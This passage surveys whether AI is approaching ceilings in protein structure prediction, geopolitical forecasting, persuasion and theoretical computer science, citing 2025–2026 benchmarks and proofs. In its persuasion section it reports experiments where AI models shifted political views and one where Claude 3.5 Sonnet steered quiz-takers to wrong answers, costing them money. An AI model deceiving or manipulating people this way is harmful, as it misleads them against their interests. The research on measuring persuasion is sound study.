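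The choice of difficult proteins is partly a guess about where the methods fail. The organisers asked for proteins that sit in cell membranes, although Kryshtafovych and colleagues had found that methods in recent contests predicted these as accurately as other proteins. That finding rested on only 15 cases, so a larger set could change it.

The first results from the conference in Rome at the end of November 2026 were rankings. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the structures they produce. The report relies on the supercomputer centre's own account.

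These rankings do not show whether accuracy improved for either single proteins or complexes, because some team comes first even in a year without progress. Average scores would not show this either, because the organisers chose harder targets. A fair comparison requires running an unchanged older system, such as AlphaFold3, on the same targets.

Other work in 2026 also moved away from small gains in single-protein accuracy. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes how ESMFold2, a newer model, produced an open atlas that greatly expands the number of proteins with predicted structures. DeepMind broke up its AlphaFold team the same year. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph reports that scientists were not alarmed, because the system had largely done the task it was built for and outside researchers were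 already continuing the work.

General-purpose AI models have also begun to predict protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that AI coding agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that such models mostly recall information about proteins from their training data. It also cites a benchmark on which they beat the best automatic methods from early CASP contests, but those methods were far weaker than AlphaFold2. These results are not evidence that the limit for single proteins has moved.

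The field therefore has good reason to consider its original question, what shape a single natural protein usually takes, mostly answered to within the precision of its reference data. A plateau on that question is weak evidence of a plateau on the questions that replaced it, where many predictions are clearly wrong by more than experimental error can explain.

### How to tell a perfect prediction from one that is as good as an experiment

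Because a repeat experiment underestimates the noise ceiling, a prediction can agree with an experiment as closely as a second experiment would and still be imperfect. Let σ be the typical error of an experimental structure and τ the typical error of a prediction. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two structures is

√(σ² + τ²)

Two experiments that each have an error of σ differ by √(σ² + σ²), or about 1.4σ. The table uses invented errors to compare a perfect prediction with one that has an error of 0.4 Å.

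| Error of the experiment | Difference from a perfect prediction | Difference from a prediction with an error of 0.4 Å | Difference from a second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 Å | 0.40 Å | 0.57 Å | 0.57 Å |
| 0.2 Å | 0.20 Å | 0.45 Å | 0.28 Å |
| 0.1 Å | 0.10 Å | 0.41 Å | 0.14 Å |

With the least precise experiment, the imperfect prediction matches the measured structure exactly as well as a second experiment does. More precise experiments reveal its error, because the distance between the measured structure and the perfect prediction keeps shrinking, while the distance to the imperfect one levels off at about 0.4 Å.

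The calculation assumes that predictions and experiments make unrelated errors, which may not be true. AlphaFold learned from structures measured mostly in crystals, so it may have learned some of the distortions that crystals cause. It would then agree with new crystal structures better than a perfect prediction of the protein in a cell would. Measuring the same protein with a different technique would help reveal this. The poorer agreement with NMR structures might be a sign of this, or might only mean that those structures are less precise.

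Researchers can also compare the predicted and published structures with the raw data. If the prediction fits better, the published structure is probably the one in error, as may have happened with the three CASP16 targets that the assessor suggested improving. If the published structure fits clearly better, the prediction is wrong for the molecule under the experimental conditions, however good its score.

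In one unusual test, CASP16 used repeated experiments to estimate a noise ceiling. Participants predicted the arrangement of water and ions around a piece of RNA. Two independent cryo-electron microscopy studies had measured this arrangement, and the organisers used the agreement between them to estimate the best possible score. All 18 submissions fell considerably short. Differences in the solution or damage from the electron beam may explain part of the gap, but random measurement error alone probably does not. If two separate laboratories measured each of a few dozen ordinary proteins in the same way, the organisers could check directly whether the best single-protein predictions have reached their limit.

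## Are human affairs too random for anyone to predict much better?

Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable by running a model of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting conditions. Nobody has a comparable model of an election, a war or a child's life, so views about the limits of predicting human affairs depend mainly on how well people and machines have predicted them so far.

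The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that high irreducible error limits performance at many real-world mental tasks, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They accept that AI will far surpass people at a few other tasks, as it has in chess. But they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

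These predictions could come true even if the explanation is wrong. AI might fail to surpass the best human forecasters because its methods have stalled, even though much better forecasts are possible. The predictions are also somewhat vague. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) An AI system that beat human forecasters only because it was better calibrated might not count against the predictions.

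### Why nobody knows the best possible score

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, points out that someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

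If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Here (q − p)² is the forecaster's error, and p(1 − p) is the irreducible error. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the irreducible error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so even a perfect forecaster can't expect a better score. For events with a true probability of 99%, the best expected score is about 0.01. A forecaster who is 10 percentage points off on every question scores only 0.01 worse than a perfect one, so small differences in Brier scores can reflect fairly large errors in the probabilities.

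Nobody knows p. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 1,000 events, and 700 of them happen. Perhaps every event had a 70% chance, in which case 0.21 is the best anyone could do. Or perhaps an expert with the same information could have worked out exactly which 700 would happen, in which case the best possible score is zero. The forecaster's score and calibration record are the same in both cases. If somebody later scores 0.15 on the same questions, and the sample is large enough to rule out luck, then 0.21 was not the best possible score, but if nobody beats 0.21, a better score may still be possible.

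Fudenberg and colleagues measured completeness in economics experiments where they could observe many people facing identical choices, but a forecaster can't observe the same election a thousand times. Researchers can still measure how much better a forecaster does than a naive guess. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this with 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. It compares AI models with a base rate, the overall share of events that happened, because a low Brier score alone doesn't show how much information a model's forecasts contain about each question. A forecaster can get a very low score by giving low probabilities to a long list of unlikely wars. The base rate sets the naive end of the completeness scale, but the irreducible error at the other end remains unknown.

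### What 160 teams could predict about children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge produced some of the best evidence that predictions from data about people can have a low ceiling. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who reported the results in 2020, used a long-running study of American families. They gave research teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions on other families, whose outcomes they had kept secret.

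In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The measure of accuracy was R², which is 0 for someone who predicts the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

The best R² was about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for every child, because √0.8 is about 0.89. The best models, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something similar.

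Teams that used very different methods made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. If the choice of method had been the main problem, at least one team would probably have done much better than the rest. But all the teams shared the same data, and the training set had about six times as many variables as families. Nobody can learn subtle patterns reliably from so few families, so adding more might have improved the predictions even without new kinds of information.

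Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, investigated the causes in a follow-up published in 2024. They interviewed 40 of the families at length and combined what they learned with a mathematical breakdown of the error. Let X be the recorded facts about a family, Y the outcome, f(X) the best possible prediction from those facts, and g(X) the prediction a model actually makes. Then

average squared error = average of (Y − f(X))² + average of (f(X) − g(X))²

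The first term is the irreducible error. The second, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, arises when the model has too few examples or its method does not suit the problem. Irreducible error can arise, for example, because a parent fell ill after the last interview, the survey never asked about a helpful neighbour, or a mother misremembered her income.

For example, suppose the squared error of always predicting the average is 100 and a model reduces it to 80. If the best possible prediction from the same records would leave an error of 70, that is the floor, and the remaining 10 of the model's error is learning error. Recording one more important fact might lower the floor from 70 to 45, so missing data raises the floor just as chance does. The contest could measure only the total error, which is 80 here, and 40 interviews can show that each source of error exists but not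 how much each contributes. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that we should expect life outcomes to be hard to predict in many cases, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's general idea only indirectly, because geopolitical forecasters can read current news and so usually have more information than they would get from a survey that ended six years before the outcome.

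### AI against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been exceptionally accurate. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives their Brier score as 0.081, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

By July 2026 the gap had closed. The leading system in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came from the company Cassi AI and combines several language models with automated searches for current information. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about two times in five (a one-sided p-value of 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind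 were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

The benchmark uses two types of questions. Computers generate some from data such as share prices and economic statistics, which gives AI an advantage because it can look up many past values. In preliminary results from July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. The other questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, often concern one-off events and are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on these too, and was the first system from a named developer to do so.

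However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the newer systems answered different questions about later events. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objects that claims of AI superiority are only hypotheses until both sides forecast the same questions at the same time with the same information. His company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but his objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to correct for differences in question difficulty, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

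The market questions have a further problem, because forecasters see a market price along with each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since among hundreds of entries a few will look good by luck. The comparison is demanding because the price forecasters saw was ten days older. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing significantly better than the market. Their Brier scores were 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's, and both leads would be significant if they were the only entries tested.

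Repeating the older price would also have beaten most entrants. On ForecastBench's index, higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The organisers' baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters could see the price too, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

People set most of those prices, so an AI system that starts from the price and adjusts it slightly will be about as accurate as people, even if much better forecasts are possible. A plateau at the human level on such questions would therefore be weak evidence of a ceiling.

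Published scores can also fall without any change in the forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index score on market questions dropped from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts for two years. Dominus attributes the drop to the pool of questions becoming harder for the markets to predict, because the index rescales everyone's score for the pool's difficulty.

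Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a cleaner comparison: a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. The score compares how much probability each team gave to the outcomes that occurred, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the confidence intervals for the first five seasons in this table.

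| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Not significantly different from zero |

Two seasons are far too few to establish a plateau, although the bots almost caught up within a year and then hardly moved, as they would at a ceiling near the human level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the last change was too small to distinguish from chance. The spring comparison covered 99 questions and had a margin of error of 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300. Bots could have a small lead for years before this contest had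 enough questions to confirm it.

Individual Pros did better than the team result suggests. In the summer season, four of the ten beat every individual bot. Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points below the Pros, so combining more forecasts doesn't help if most are poor.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held first place and five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Interim rankings in a single tournament depend partly on luck and on how many questions each entrant answers, so this result is weaker evidence than the team comparison.

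An AI system would contradict the forecasting prediction only if it beat a team of trained people on the same geopolitical questions by more than luck or better calibration could explain. None of these results shows such a margin. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply on LessWrong, counts the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be, which was premature for forecasting. The results do contradict the view that AI would stay well below the best human forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim that.

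### How far above people could a forecaster get?

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses an argument by Daniel Reeves, who helped compare forecasting methods in a 2010 study. Prediction markets had only about 3% less error than a simple statistical model on American football games, and about 6% less on films' box-office takings. If bettors predict so little better than a model based on a few obvious facts, perhaps the remaining error is due to chance.

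Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable, because few people would watch a game whose winner they already knew. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. The markets still had only about 2–4% less error than a model that used past wins and losses. But even these games are between professional teams under equal rules, so we can't infer from them how predictable wars or elections are.

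The scores suggest that geopolitics is easier to predict than sport. Alexander calculates that prediction markets beat a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, while the Metaculus Pros beat it by 0.13 on their mostly geopolitical questions. Those are Brier scores of about 0.21 and 0.12. The Metaculus set includes more questions with nearly certain answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so part of the difference has little to do with skill. The difference still shows that a floor estimated from sport can't be applied to other subjects.

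Alexander then estimates how well a much better forecaster might do. He assumes that AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it, and he uses a rough scale on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100.

| Assumed size of AI's lead over people | AI's score | AI's average forecast for an event that will happen, if a market gives it 50% |
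|---|---|---|
| As large as the gain from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| As large as the lead of an exceptional team, Samotsvety, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Comparable to chess engines' lead over grandmasters | 85 | 62% |

He considers even the smallest of these gains useful, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%. He acknowledges that the estimates are only as good as the analogies behind them. The chess analogy is the weakest, because both players can see the whole board and an engine can win through better analysis alone, while a forecaster often lacks facts that analysis can't supply.

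Different questions probably have very different floors. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may depend largely on economics and engineering that an expert could in principle understand today, as Alexander suggests. The winner of a very close election may depend on the weather on polling day or a scandal that hasn't happened yet. An average over both kinds of question would be a poor guide to either.

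### How persuasive is AI?

Persuasion is easier to measure than forecasting skill, because researchers can randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation and then compare their views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three such experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. At that rate, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would be only about three points more persuasive.

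These returns are diminishing, but they don't show a ceiling, because the gain did not shrink from one tenfold increase to the next. Other methods had larger effects. Additional training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. A forecast based only on model size would have underestimated how much models could still improve.

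Later experiments tested whether AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report in surveys. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive AI about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Learning new information was associated with changes in attitude but not with signing. The conditions that changed attitudes most were also not the ones that changed behaviour most, so studies that measure only opinions are a poor guide to what AI can get people to do.

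People in paid studies are also more attentive than most people would be elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared open and covert attempts to change people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A single open conversation with an AI arguing against the participant's view moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of that effect.

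None of this directly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction is about getting people to act against their own self-interest. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, and someone whose mind has changed may be glad to sign. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of an earlier safety evaluation, which tested whether AI could get people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so success there doesn't show that AI could talk someone into something dangerous. Their prediction also compares AI with trained people, so comparing AI with a neutral conversation can't test it.

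In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, participants took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards particular answers. The human persuaders earned a bonus for success, but the model succeeded more often, including when it argued for wrong answers. The quiz-takers it misled earned less money as a result.

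This is evidence against the persuasion prediction, but the prediction could still be true. The human persuaders were not trained professionals, and the sums were small. The quiz-takers also believed the wrong answers were right, so they were deceived about their interests and did not knowingly act against them. If deception counts, the prediction looks doubtful, because fraud usually works this way. If it doesn't, researchers would have to test the prediction by asking people to do something they know will harm them, which is ethical only when the harm is very small.

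### Chaos in brains

Heninger and Johnson argue that people may be hard to predict and manipulate because brains may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow until they change what a person does. If these differences start at the scale of atoms, no measurement could capture them all, and even a superintelligence could not predict the person's behaviour beyond a certain time. That would make it harder to gain precise, long-term control over anyone, because manipulation is easier for someone who can predict how a person will respond to each thing they see or hear.

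Heninger and Johnson's evidence is strongest at small scales. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances and not in others. Whether the whole brain is chaotic is partly unsolved, because a large network could average out the disturbances in its parts instead of amplifying them. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they don't claim to have proved it.

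Everyday behaviour shows that the limit can't apply to everything. A colleague who has caught the 8:15 train every day for ten years will probably catch it tomorrow, whatever single neurons are doing. Heninger and Johnson themselves point out that the statistics of a simple chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact course isn't. Similarly, insurers can estimate how many customers will have accidents without knowing which ones. But in more complicated chaotic systems the statistics can also change unpredictably, and a society may be such a system.

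The persuasion experiments fit this distinction. An AI can raise the share of people who sign a petition by 12.8 points without knowing which of them will sign. Chaos in individual brains would do little to prevent this kind of mass persuasion, but it would be a much greater obstacle to a plan that requires a particular official to make a particular decision next March.

### Better data and shaping events

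Some of what looks like chance in human affairs is missing information. Outside forecasters may give an early election a 30% chance when the government has already secretly decided to call one. Part of their error comes from not knowing about that decision, and someone with access to the right emails could avoid it. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the limit on forecasting to the "inherent stochasticity" of events, but we can't tell from the accuracy of today's forecasters how much of their error comes from chance and how much from missing information.

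AI might also find patterns that people have missed in existing data. In Asia Times, the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that human thinking may be close to its limit for some tasks. He also suggests that parts of the world follow patterns that are not chaotic but are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. His example is language, for which researchers spent decades looking for simple rules before language models learned to produce it fluently. He thinks politics and economics might contain similar patterns. The Fragile Families results are a reason not to assume this, since machine learning predicted little better there than a model with four variables. However, a dataset of a few thousand families is small by AI standards.

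A capable actor can also change events instead of predicting them. A mediator who wants two countries to sign an agreement can make an offer, see who objects, and revise it, without having to forecast whether they will sign. A sailor in gusty wind similarly holds a course by correcting each deviation, even though the next gust is unpredictable. Constant feedback keeps small errors from growing, so control may be possible for much longer than prediction.

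Conversation gives a persuader this kind of feedback. In two of the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations with AI were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. A conversation also takes longer and holds people's attention, so the ability to respond may not explain the whole difference.

Feedback only helps actors who can observe the effects of their actions and keep responding to them, and in human affairs other people respond too. Rivals may make counteroffers, and people who notice an attempt to influence them may stop listening. The covert assistant could keep trying for eight weeks, but it still achieved far less than one open conversation.

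## Where can a limit be proved, and where is none in sight?

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that every possible method needs at least a certain number of steps. If an existing method needs no more than that, the task has no room left for improvement, as with solved board games. Such a proof is the strongest evidence for a ceiling, but nobody can calculate how accurately an ideal forecaster would predict elections. AI systems found several important proofs of this kind in 2026. The same systems are advancing quickly in mathematics itself, where no ceiling is in sight.

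### Sorting five people by height

Suppose someone has to line up five people by height and may only ask which of two people is taller. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Each question has two possible answers, so six questions can produce at most 2⁶ = 64 different sequences of answers. At least two of the 120 orders would give the same sequence, and nobody could tell them apart. Every method therefore needs at least seven questions in the worst case.

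Five people can be put in order of height with seven comparisons, and no amount of intelligence could reduce that number to six. We first compare A with B and C with D. Suppose B and D are the taller ones. We then compare B with D, and suppose D is taller. After these three comparisons, we know that A is shorter than B, B is shorter than D, and C is shorter than D. To place E among A, B and D, we compare E with B and then with either A or D, which brings the total to five. C is shorter than D, so we only need to place it among the others below D, who are A, B and perhaps E. This takes at most two more comparisons.

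A counting argument does not always give the true limit. Twelve items have 479,001,600 possible orders, which is less than 2²⁹, so counting does not rule out a method that sorts them with 29 comparisons. A computer search in the 1960s showed that no such method exists and that the minimum is 30. A lower bound is therefore only certain to be the ceiling when a known method meets it.

### Shannon's limit on communication

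In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved a limit for sending messages over an unreliable line. Suppose the line flips each transmitted bit with probability p. The sender can protect the message by adding extra bits, and the receiver uses them to correct errors. Shannon showed that each transmitted bit can carry at most

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of the message if the receiver is to recover it almost without error. At any rate below C, some code makes the chance of an error as small as the sender likes. At rates above C, no code can.

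If the line flips 11% of the bits, C is almost exactly 0.5, so slightly more than two transmitted bits per message bit are enough. The obvious method of sending every bit three times and taking the majority uses three bits per message bit and still gets 3.4% of the message wrong.

Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist but did not provide a practical one, and engineers needed more than 40 years to get close. The turbo codes of 1993 needed about 17% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed less than 1% more. It used blocks of ten million bits, which are far too long for a phone call because the receiver has to wait for the whole block. Shorter blocks can't get as close to the minimum. Still, engineers in the 1980s knew exactly where the ceiling was, so they could tell that their codes had only hit a method plateau.

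### Spanning trees and the need to read the input

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding one whose running time grows in proportion to the number of links. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that doing this without random choices had been a huge open problem for decades, though a method that used them had achieved it and the best earlier method without them was extremely close. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that their main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

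No method's running time can grow more slowly than the number of links, because every method has to examine them all. Zadeh (2026) gives the argument in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* for networks that stay connected when any one link is removed. If a method never compares a certain link's price with another, that link could be the cheapest of all and belong in the minimum spanning tree, or it could be the most expensive and not belong. The method would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Every link must therefore take part in a comparison, and each comparison covers two links, so m links require at least m/2 comparisons.

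The two bounds grow at the same rate, but they don't determine the constant factor. An early analysis of the new approach proved that 944 comparisons per link are enough. Zadeh reduced this to 5.824 and proved that some networks need more than 1.641 per link.

His introductory example uses the same counting as the sorting problem. Six towns have 15 possible links, and there are ten ways to divide the towns into two groups of three. For each division, the three links inside one group are the cheapest, the three inside the other group come next, and the nine between the groups are the most expensive. The finished tree reveals the division, because only one of its links joins the two groups. Finding the tree requires two comparisons in each group to identify the most expensive of its three links, and eight more to identify the cheapest of the nine links between the groups. Those 12 comparisons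 produce at least 2¹² = 4,096 sequences of answers for each division, or 40,960 in total. Fifteen comparisons allow only 32,768 sequences, so some prices require at least 16 comparisons, which is more than one per link.

### The 0.878 limit for Max-Cut

Some ceilings depend on unproved assumptions, the most important of which is P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems in NP can't be solved efficiently.

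Max-Cut asks for a division of a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method always finds the best division, but an approximation may be good enough. Assigning points to groups at random cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. It represents each point by an arrow from the centre of a sphere in many dimensions, and arranges the arrows to maximise the total, over all links, of

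(1 − cos θ)/2

where θ is the angle between the two linked arrows. A computer can do this efficiently. The total is at least as large as the number of links in the best division, because any division corresponds to an arrangement with all arrows pointing in one of two opposite directions. The method then slices the sphere through its centre at random, and the arrows on each side form a group. The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/π. The worst case for a single link is therefore the smallest value of

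(θ/π) / ((1 − cos θ)/2)

which is about 0.878, at an angle of about 134 degrees. On average, the method cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best division.

For years nobody knew whether an efficient method for Max-Cut could guarantee more than the 87.8% of the 1995 method. The best proof based on P ≠ NP alone ruled out only guarantees above 16/17, or 94.1%. Theorists had also shown that 87.8% was the limit if both P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture were true. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whose assessment Aaronson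 (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI also proved the Max-Cut limit without using the conjecture. If P ≠ NP, therefore, no efficient method can offer a better guarantee than the 1995 one.

### What such theorems leave open

The Max-Cut limit applies to guarantees that cover every network, so an efficient method may still do much better on most of them. For example, if a network can be divided so that every link is cut, a program can find that division by putting one point in the first group, its neighbours in the second, their neighbours in the first, and so on. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, points out that software can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of problems as hard as any in NP. Fortnow treats such a hardness proof as a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up.

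A proved limit also holds only under its assumptions. The limit of seven comparisons no longer holds if someone can measure the five people with a tape, because each measurement gives more than a yes-or-no answer. The Max-Cut limit would lose its basis if P turned out to equal NP.

Another widely used assumption did fail in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it within days of each other. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method, apart from a minor factor, as

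2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other limits, which are now unproved, although some may still be true.

The theoretical result showed that the old limit was wrong, but it doesn't let anyone solve real problems faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

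### When experts guess where the limit is

For most tasks, nobody has proved whether a limit exists, so experts have to guess. One common reason to believe in a limit is that many capable people have tried to beat it and failed. Gasarch says such failures are worth noting but are not mathematical evidence, in notes included in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) and written about two years earlier. Such failures can be misleading, as they were for matrix multiplication.

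A square matrix is a grid of numbers with n rows and n columns. The school method for multiplying two of them takes about n³ multiplications. Researchers have lowered the exponent since 1969, and Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records. The last column of this table shows how much the work grows when n becomes ten times as large.

| Date | Best exponent | Growth in work |
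|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 1,000 times |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 641 times |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 238 times |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 235 times |
| August 2026 | 2.3712 | 235 times |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 178 times |

Between 1990 and August 2026 the exponent fell by only 0.005. A forecaster who fitted a curve to these records would have put the limit close to 2.37. The plateau came from the methods in use, and OpenAI's AI system ended it in October with a completely different approach.

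In late November, OpenAI proved that the true exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 2.25. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that any circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The best method had therefore reached its ceiling in October, seven weeks before anyone could tell. Until then, many theorists were confident that the exponent was 2, and nobody had proved that it was any higher, but it would have been a mistake to assume that plenty of headroom remained. The proof does not rule out faster methods using circuits that work on individual bits.

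Gasarch had guessed in October that 2.25 might be final, partly because it is a "pretty" number and 2.3712 is not. That reasoning failed for multiplying two n-digit binary numbers. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that a method with about n log n steps existed, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one in 2019. OpenAI's system beat it in October 2026, although the formula had looked natural enough to be the limit.

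The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies, had a similar history. The standard method takes about N log N steps for N measurements, and nobody improved on that growth rate from the 1960s until October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI then proved the true figure is close to N √(log N) for circuits built from simple linear steps. So a record can be well short of the limit after 60 years or already at it after seven weeks. Not having seen a limit is therefore weak evidence about whether one is near, unless researchers have tools that would probably have revealed it.

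### Why mathematics does not run out of harder problems

Mathematics as a whole has no final level, and this can be proved. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether a given program stops by trying every possible proof of "this program stops" up to that length. If none worked, the program would run forever. Turing's result rules this out, so however fast a formula grows, some theorems have shortest proofs that are longer still. A mathematician with more time or a better computer can always prove more.

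This doesn't tell us how far machines can get ahead of people on problems people care about. The AI results of 2026 are better evidence. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, but human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

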